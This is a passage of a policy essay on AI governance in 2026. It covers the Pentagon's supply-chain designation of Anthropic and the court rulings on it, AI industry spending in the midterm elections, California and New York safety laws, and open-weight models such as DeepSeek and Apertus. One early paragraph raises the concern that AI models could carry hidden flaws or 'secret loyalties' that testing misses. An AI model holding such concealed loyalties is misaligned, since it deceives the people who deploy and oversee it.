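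The government's worry about hidden changes deserves more sympathy. Its lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Davidson and colleagues' warning about secret loyalties raises the same problem. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that the problem applies to every supplier's models. Testing may well miss a carefully hidden flaw. But if that is a reason to exclude Anthropic, it is also a reason to be wary of the companies that replaced it, including any that are secretly loyal to the officials in charge.

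The rulings conflict more directly on retaliation, since both courts were considering the same dispute. Neither court has to follow the other. For now, Lin's injunction blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, while the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. The aircraft-parts company can therefore use Claude for its civilian advertisements, but the Pentagon can forbid it to use Claude in work for the armed forces. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also advises contractors to look for indirect uses, such as another supplier's software that uses Claude.

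### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

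The full court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, particularly in a dispute about military equipment, where judges tend to defer to the government.

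If the decision stands, it may affect companies that the Pentagon never designates. Lyskawa (2026), in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, reports that contractors may become more careful about publicising their disputes. The public learned about the Pentagon's terms largely because Anthropic argued about them publicly, and a company that objects privately and then gives way leaves no such record.

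### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer, of the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, makes the argument more carefully in an institute statement. He says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but it can't become embedded in military systems and still keep a private veto over lawful operations.

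There are good reasons for this view. Voters can remove a president and Congress can stop paying for a weapon, but neither can remove Anthropic's founders, who control most of the company's votes. Different suppliers would also set different limits, and an officer in combat shouldn't have to remember which limits apply to which model. If one company may refuse to help with autonomous weapons for reasons of conscience, another may refuse to help defend an ally its owners dislike.

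But Anthropic had much less than a veto. It could not switch Claude off on the Pentagon's systems, and it had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth said he had plenty to choose from. The move took about seven months, which gave Anthropic some temporary bargaining power but no final say over any operation. The worry about a veto would be much more serious if only one company made good enough models, or if all the leading companies agreed on the same limits, because a few executives would then be setting national policy.

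A supplier also knows things about its product that the customer may not. A manufacturer can warn that a helicopter is unsafe above a certain altitude without taking over the air force's decisions. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly a warning of this kind. The Pentagon had good reason to listen, though it could test the claim and might reasonably disagree.

Anthropic has no comparable expertise on how much surveillance a democracy should allow, and an elected government has a better claim to decide that. But elections work worst as a check on surveillance, because voters can't judge a secret programme. The government's own lawyers decide, at least at first, whether a use is lawful, and the people under surveillance may never learn that they have something to challenge. A supplier's refusal can start a public debate, though it is a poor substitute for one.

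Much of the disagreement disappears if the government decides what its forces do, which Amodei accepted, and each company decides what it sells, which Thayer accepts. They still disagree about what the government may do to a company that refuses. Losing the contract is fair, since the Pentagon needs a product that does what it wants. Hegseth's order to contractors was a punishment, because it covered business unrelated to defence. The surviving designation is harder to classify. Its defenders can say that it only keeps an unsuitable product out of military work, including the work of subcontractors. Its critics object that it still applies a label meant for saboteurs to a company that said openly what it would not do.

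Michael has continued to defend it. He told CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that Claude was a risk to the supply chain if arms makers could not use it for those purposes. That is a sensible reason for an arms maker to buy a different product. The restrictions he described were also wider than the two in dispute in February, and he may have meant Anthropic's ordinary terms of service.

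### What Congress could do

Under an "any lawful use" contract, the law sets the limits, so Congress could change them for every supplier at once. It could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to combine purchased data into profiles of Americans. It could also set a reliability standard that autonomous weapons must meet before use. The main rule on such weapons is now a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

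Legislation would meet both sides' objections better than a contract can. Elected officials would make the decision in public, and a company that cared about the limits would not lose business to less careful rivals. Congress might permit uses that Anthropic refuses to support. Anthropic could then still decline to sell, but it could no longer say that the law had failed to keep up.

Congress could also amend the supply chain laws, for example by stating that a restriction a supplier openly declares is not manipulation. If Congress prefers the D.C. Circuit's broad reading, it could keep that reading but require the Pentagon to hear a company's response before designating it. Anthropic had no chance to respond before its designation took effect.

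Congress seems unlikely to do much. It made little use of the role it already had in this case. The older statute requires the defence secretary to tell congressional committees which less drastic measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed none, and Lin noted that Congress did not ask for more information. Members who want to avoid a fight with a president of their own party can leave the matter to the courts. A new limit on the president's powers would also normally need his signature.

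Europe has a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin points out that a European company that refused a military use would therefore have to rely on its contract.

### Are companies and the armed forces one bloc?

Mills thought that the people at the top of companies, the armed forces and the state were much alike. In 2026 some of them opposed each other in court, and there were also divisions within their institutions. Former civilian heads of the armed services, retired senior officers and the former defence secretary Leon Panetta filed briefs supporting Anthropic. So did four technology trade groups and employees of OpenAI and Google, which were supplying the Pentagon. Thayer's brief was the only outside one supporting the government in the Washington case.

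The trade groups had practical reasons for supporting Anthropic. In a passage Lin quotes, they described terminated contracts and companies that had to rebuild products containing Claude. They also feared that the government might do the same to their other members without findings or process. Defending a competitor was in their own interest, so their support doesn't show that they shared Anthropic's view of surveillance or weapons.

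The two sides also agreed on more than their public statements suggest. Anthropic was willing to supply the government and had accepted almost every military use, and the dispute was over the two that remained. In April, while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, its leaders were discussing cybersecurity work with the White House, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use the company's Mythos model.

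Eisenhower worried about the arms industry's influence on the government. In this dispute most of the pressure came from the government, which could do far more damage to Anthropic than Anthropic could do in return. The company survived partly because most of its money comes from civilian customers. A firm that depended on defence contracts could hardly have refused the Pentagon's terms. Thomas's argument that competition weeds out dissenters therefore fits the defence market, where Anthropic lost its place, better than it fits the company as a whole, which kept growing.

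None of this kept the Pentagon from getting AI on its own terms. In 2018 Palantir was ready to take over from Google, and in 2026 OpenAI had an agreement within hours. The armed forces need only one capable supplier to get what they want. A particular use would be blocked only if every such supplier refused it or Congress prohibited it.

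## AI companies' money in American elections and lawmaking

A law can bind every AI company at once, unlike a charter or a contract, so companies and their investors have good reason to care what lawmakers write. They have lobbied over the main AI safety bills since 2024, and in the 2026 midterm elections they and their allies spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates for Congress. But they wanted different things, and some of the money went to opposite sides of the same race.

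### Who gets their way in American politics

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes in national policy. They estimated support for each change among people with middle incomes and among those at the 90th percentile, who stood in for economic elites. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups and industries supported or opposed each change, and checked whether the government made it within four years.

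Middle-income support for a policy change seemed to predict its adoption when considered alone, but had almost no effect after controlling for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. Changes happened about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported them, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. The political system also resists change in general. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

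Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, about 90%. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens and Page had noted that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want because the affluent want them too. When the two groups agree, researchers can't tell which one the government was listening to, and the groups rarely disagreed. Gilens and Page also defined the "elite" broadly. They used households at the 90th percentile, whose income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars was closer to a dentist's than to a billionaire investor's.

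AI regulation is a useful case because much of the industry disagrees with the public. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll of November 2026 said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A year earlier, 80% of adults in a Gallup poll cited in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. These polls show which way voters lean but not which provisions they want, and someone who wants safe AI may have no view on whether a company should report an accident within three days or 15.

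### Two networks with opposite aims

Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Public First followed a few months later to back candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The spending figures and results below come from NDTV Profit's reporting in the week of the election.

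| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million (not for elections); Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future gets most of its money from very few people. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks election filings, puts the network's receipts at $80.8 million. About 93% of that came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows Andreessen Horowitz contributing $25 million in February and attributing half to each of its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. An affiliated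 non-profit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

Estimates of the network's spending vary widely. Citation Needed counts $37.3 million in direct spending for or against candidates in 50 races, well below the $54 million in the table, which may include state races and other costs. The lead committee had paid out about $52 million by mid-October, but Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* points out that $47 million of this went to other committees. Adding these transfers to the cost of the advertisements they paid for would count the same dollars twice.

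Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the rival network, on condition that none of it went to influencing elections (Anthropic, 2026). The gift could still increase election spending indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for the group's public education work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei's $1 million was a personal gift with no such condition.

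These committees account for only part of what people with AI businesses spent. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans gave $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. These donors also care about taxes, cryptocurrency and other issues, so not all of this should be counted as AI money.

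### The Bores and Graham races

The most expensive race was the June primary in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The spending against Bores helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

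The campaign also created problems for its funders. After Bores lost, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million because so many OpenAI employees objected. OpenAI's staff had also used their power in 2023, when they brought back their chief executive. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

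The largest sum of AI money spent on a competitive race in November went to South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%, in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But Republicans did badly nearly everywhere, so Graham might have lost even without the AI money or the nickname.

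Public First's record was mixed too. It spent $857,426 supporting Scott Singer, a Florida Republican who lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. The winning candidates it backed included Manny Rutinel, who promoted AI regulation in Colorado's legislature, and Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety bills.

### What the win rates leave out

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, or 90% if both undecided races are counted as wins. Public First's candidates won 59%. This difference does not show that Leading the Future was much more influential, because a committee that backed 40 incumbents who were certain to win and eight challengers who were certain to lose would have a success rate of 83% without changing any votes.

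Leading the Future did something similar in the autumn. A few days before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The rate also ignores how much the network spent on each candidate, and it excludes Bores because the network was trying to defeat him. By Citation Needed's count, the Bores and Graham races together accounted for 36% of the network's direct spending.

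Donors may back safe candidates to gain access to them afterwards, but some winners don't support their donors' positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Spending that wins no elections can still influence lawmaking if other legislators see what happened to Bores and decide not to regulate AI. A better measure of influence would compare the votes of members who received support with those of similar members who didn't. That won't be possible until the new Congress has voted on AI bills.

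The industry has an advantage if it only wants to stop federal legislation, because a bill has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to override state AI rules, which would take a bill that faces the same obstacles.

### California: a veto and a narrower law

SB 1047, Wiener's 2024 bill, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe, such as mass casualties, and let the state's attorney general sue those that broke the rules.

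OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI said it would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Anthropic instead asked for amendments that would drop a proposed state agency and limit the state's power to act before harm occurred. The legislature removed the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his own AI company.

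Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might miss smaller ones in risky uses. That objection was reasonable, but it doesn't explain why he signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53, also by Wiener, again concentrated on the largest models but placed much lighter requirements on their developers.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It has no shutdown requirement, no ban on unreasonably risky releases and no audits, which an earlier draft would have required from 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. It got a small part of this, since the state can accept an equivalent federal standard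 for reporting incidents.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion works out to about $1 million every eight minutes. Publicity may deter a large company more than the fine, because the company could lose customers over a false statement about safety.

### New York: the RAISE Act before and after

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with stronger terms than California's SB 53. Investors and trade groups opposed it and argued for a single national standard. Leading the Future launched its first advertisement against Bores on 10 December, while the bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. She signed it later that month, after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

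| | As passed in June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
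| New state oversight office | No | Yes |

The opponents wanted a veto and got a much weaker law instead. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed version and asked for federal legislation. It dropped the ban on risky releases, which was the part most likely to make a company do something it didn't want to do. But the reporting deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and the new office will have staff to monitor these companies for the state. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

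The timing of the advertisement doesn't prove that it influenced Governor Hochul. She also had to consider what it would cost companies to follow two different state laws, and matching California's law was a sensible way to reduce that cost. But she could have reduced it without cutting the fines by 90%.

### Attempts to override the states

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without creating federal safety rules to replace them. Amodei publicly opposed this moratorium as too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and the final law included no such moratorium.

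Supporters tried again in December, through the annual defence bill, and failed. Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some broadband money. Such an order can put pressure on states, but only Congress or the courts can set aside their laws. Whether to override state AI laws was still the main dispute between the two election networks in November 2026, as UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* explains.

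So far, some of the richest companies in the world have failed to get the moratorium, even with the president on their side. This fits badly with a simple reading of Gilens and Page, in which affluent people and organised interest groups get what they want, but better with their finding that changes of any kind are hard to make. The moratorium's opponents were also well organised, and included state officials from both parties.

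### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", but agencies cannot fine a company for breaking it, nor can courts use it to order a company to delay a model.

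The accord could still have some effect. If a company tells customers it follows the accord but secretly ignores it, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deception under existing consumer law. Good auditors could also find problems that managers had missed. The government can put informal pressure on a company that leaves, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, though a president can use such pressure for reasons unrelated to safety. All of this depends on the people in office wanting to act, and the accord gives injured members of the public no new right to sue.

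In July, Anthropic called for governments to check companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and ultimately be able to slow or block the release of a dangerous model. The accord it signed in September includes outside checks, but not civil penalties or the power to slow or block a release.

### When companies ask for regulation

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. A captured rule can therefore be too strict as well as too weak. If every AI developer had to buy a $5 million licence, for example, the fee would take 0.01% of revenue from a company earning $50 billion and half from a start-up earning $10 million.

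Some AI companies have asked for rules that would bind them, which is one reply to the charge of capture. Anthropic supported SB 53, and on 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation, according to Reuters. This is evidence against the idea that every company wants no rules, but it doesn't show that the rules they want are good for everyone else. OpenAI's call came in the same year that its president was the second-largest funder of a network seeking light regulation, and a national law could be a way to get rid of stricter state laws.

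California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would in its original form have given AI developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries if they voluntarily obtained certification that they met safety standards. Private bodies approved by the state would have issued the certificates. This could have been a good bargain for the public if the certifiers were demanding and independent. But developers could choose their certifier, so a strict one might have lost business to a lenient one, and people harmed by a certified developer's model would have found it harder to win compensation.

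A rule's likely effects are a better guide to whether it serves the public than its supporters' motives, because a self-interested company can support a good law. Anthropic, for example, wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors and might also make the world safer. A rule that protects the public should stop large developers from doing at least some things they would otherwise do, and someone they don't pay or choose should be able to enforce it. Rules that protect incumbents instead put the heaviest burden on companies too small to cause the harm in question.

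By this standard, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't look like attempts to keep out competitors, because their main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Their weakness is that they require little of large developers beyond what several already did voluntarily. A federal law that copied these duties and cancelled every other state AI law would mainly benefit the companies. If it also let an independent agency stop a dangerous release, the companies would give up something in return.

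## Freely released AI models: DeepSeek in China and Apertus in Switzerland

Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model's trained parameters, or weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Apertus, a project of Swiss public institutions, release their models this way. If such models are good enough, a few incumbents might be unable to keep AI to themselves even if they owned most of the money and computers.

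### What a release hands over

Anyone with a model's weights can run it on their own computers, so the developer never sees what they ask it. They can also study how it works inside and adapt it with further training. A hospital, for example, could train it on its own records without sending them to anyone. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer also can't change or withdraw a model once people are using their own copies. The same is true of a vaccine once it has been given, but not of a rented AI service.

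The weights don't show what data a model was trained on. The Swiss team's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), criticizes most open-weight developers for revealing little about their training data beyond its size. A release also doesn't include the computing power to train the next version, or the everyday conversations that large companies use to improve their models. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that the Swiss team began getting such conversations only in September 2026, from users of Proton's AI assistant who agree to share them.

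Running a large model is expensive too. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A typical AI chip at the time held 80 gigabytes, so R1 needs at least nine of them. A server of that size costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The smaller version of Apertus has 8 billion parameters and needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, which a good gaming computer can provide.

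Most people who want to use the largest open models therefore rent them from a cloud company, and companies own about 80% of the computing power in large AI clusters. But many hosts can offer the same open model, so a customer who dislikes one host's prices or terms can switch to another and keep using the same model.

### DeepSeek's money and models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which CNA's *DeepSeek's outside funding draws interest from Alibaba, Chinese state funds* describes as DeepSeek's parent. The company was new to AI but had substantial resources, because High-Flyer had already bought thousands of advanced chips for trading.

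DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, works through a problem in steps before answering. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it arrived four months after OpenAI's first such model, o1-preview, whereas open developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. Investors were alarmed by the idea that a small company could compete so cheaply. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* puts the resulting fall in global markets at $1 trillion.

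DeepSeek's famous low cost of about $5.6 million was for V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company later put the additional training for R1 at $294,000. DeepSeek acknowledges in its V3 report that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. It is a fair price for repeating the final run if someone already knows exactly what to do, but a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend.

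DeepSeek's later fundraising gives a better idea of what it costs to keep competing. In June 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first round open to outside investors, though about 20 billion yuan reportedly came from Liang. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* says that most investors had to accept a five-year lock-up and no voting rights. In October, the company was completing a second round of about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The two rounds would total about $22 billion, which is nearly 4,000 times the advertised cost of V3 and R1 but much less than the more than $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised.

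V4, released in April 2026, runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. For generated text, DeepSeek charges about one thirty-fifth of what OpenAI charges for GPT-5.5. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyber attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Low prices like these pass much of the gain from AI to its users, as Nordhaus's account of innovation would predict.

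Open models have also become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, surely an exaggeration, but that newer Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

### State influence and military use

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to let the armed forces and the civilian economy share technology, staff and research facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. American officials have often described it as removing the separation between Chinese companies and the army. If they are right, DeepSeek is a military supplier even if Liang does not want it to be.

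Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai disputed this in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). They saw the policy as an ambition that China had only partly achieved, and noted that private firms struggled to enter a defence market that state-owned manufacturers dominated. Those barriers may since have fallen for AI. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined Chinese military contract notices from 2023 and 2024, and found that many of the firms that won AI contracts had no declared state ownership. But these firms may have bid simply for the money, so their contracts don't show that the policy compels anyone.

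The state can still compel a company. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The US government also has compulsory powers, and Hegseth threatened to use one against Anthropic. But Anthropic was able to fight the Pentagon in court and won half of its case, whereas a Chinese company that refused its government could not expect an independent hearing.

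The evidence of direct military help from DeepSeek is thin. In 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services, but published no proof. The state-owned arms maker Norinco has shown a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's model, but Norinco could have downloaded the model, as anyone can, without DeepSeek's help. Reuters also reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence banned military use.

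Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because the Pentagon needed a contract to get Claude. A developer that releases its model's weights gives up the power to withhold the model from any army. People who mainly fear military control should not welcome this, though those who mainly fear corporate control may.

State influence is easier to show in DeepSeek's ownership and its chatbot's answers. The government's AI investment fund was the only outside investor in the June round to get voting rights. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*, the state also backs many of the investors in the October round. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's own service avoids subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. But the Chinese government's control over DeepSeek doesn't extend to what people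 abroad do with the weights. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity had retrained it to discuss these subjects and published the result.

### Apertus: a public model with published methods

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions and the scripts that rebuild the training data. Outsiders can therefore check what went into the model, which they can't do with DeepSeek's models.

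The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. The team used only openly available sources and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI collection by January 2025, even where an older copy of the page was available. Training skipped some tokens in each passage so that the model would not learn to recite the whole passage. This mostly worked, but failed on some often-copied texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. These choices protect authors, who are often harmed by AI without compensation, but they also leave the model with less to learn from.

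Swisscom (2025), the telecom company that helped launch the model, says Apertus and related research received more than 10 million hours of chip time at CSCS and money from the board that oversees the federal universities. The board is contributing 20 million Swiss francs to the whole Swiss AI Initiative for 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. Training the larger model took about 6 million chip hours, not counting failures and downtime. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, that would cost about $12 million, though Apertus was trained on different chips.

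Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other downloadable models, but not with closed ones such as GPT-5. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, for Apertus, for a Meta model of the same size and for a smaller model from the non-profit Allen Institute.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | Allen Institute's OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 77.9 |
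| Hard mathematics (Hendrycks) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 44.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval, ten tries) | 73.0 | 95.8 | 69.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 62.2 |
| Common sense in 31 languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 53.0 |

Llama was nine months old when Apertus came out, yet it easily beat Apertus on most tests, even on questions about Switzerland. Apertus did better at translating Romansh, a small Swiss language that few companies would find worth supporting. Winkler, in *Apertus tested*, also found that Apertus could not catch up with the leading models. Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* points out that the makers of Apertus meant it as a base for others to adapt, rather than a rival to ChatGPT.

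Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but says that weakness on key tasks still limits its competitiveness. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, added support for images and step-by-step reasoning. The public can use it through a service run by the non-profit Public AI.

### More computing is only part of the answer

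The most obvious explanation for Apertus's weak results is that its Swiss makers had too little computing power. Epoch AI estimates how many calculations went into training various models, but calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The figure for Apertus comes from its makers.

| Model | Released | Calculations in training (septillions) | Compared with Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 0.6 times |
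| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.7 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 3 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 10 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 74 times |

GPT-5 used about ten times as much computing power as Apertus, an amount a small country would find hard to match. But DeepSeek-V3.2 used less than Apertus and only a fifth as much as GPT-4. Even so, it scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score (GPT-5's is 150).

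DeepSeek's advantage must therefore come mostly from its methods and data. Its model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, which saves computing. DeepSeek also put more work into training by trial and error on mathematics and code, a step the first Apertus had not yet gone through. A public project could copy much of this because DeepSeek publishes its methods.

DeepSeek may also have benefited from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI accused it of this in 2025. If open developers rely on distillation, they can follow the leading companies closely but will have difficulty overtaking them, and those companies could make distillation harder by restricting access to their models.

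### A lead of a few months

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, compared with its earlier figure of three months. The gap in ability was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

In July, AISI measured the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests. AISI gives the longer attacks less weight because it ran fewer of them, and it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its methods to them.

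The gap may have stopped closing. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months on cyber tasks, this time for the newer GLM-5.3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint British and American government test found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show.

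By any of these figures, a company keeps a particular ability to itself for less than a year or so, as long as someone keeps releasing models freely. For most work, that gives the company little control. A firm that wants AI to summarise contracts can use a free model that is several months behind and hardly notice the difference. But a few months could matter a lot to someone planning a cyber attack or a coup, because the advantage comes from having the ability before the defenders do. If AI starts to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could also grow into the kind that Bostrom feared later buyers would never make up.

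### Releases can stop but can't be undone

Meta was once the best-known advocate of open models, and many open projects started from its Llama models. But in April 2026 it offered its new leading model, Muse Spark, only through its own servers. Alibaba does the same with some of its strongest Qwen models. Google and OpenAI have released weights, but for smaller models than the ones they sell.

This pattern makes commercial sense. A company that is behind can use free models to attract developers and undercut the leaders, but it has less reason to give its models away once it could charge for them. DeepSeek may soon face that choice because it is preparing to list on the stock market, and its new shareholders will want profits. Liang has told investors that he puts research ahead of short-term profit and will keep releasing models. He controls the company much as Anthropic's founders control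 theirs, so that promise depends mostly on him.

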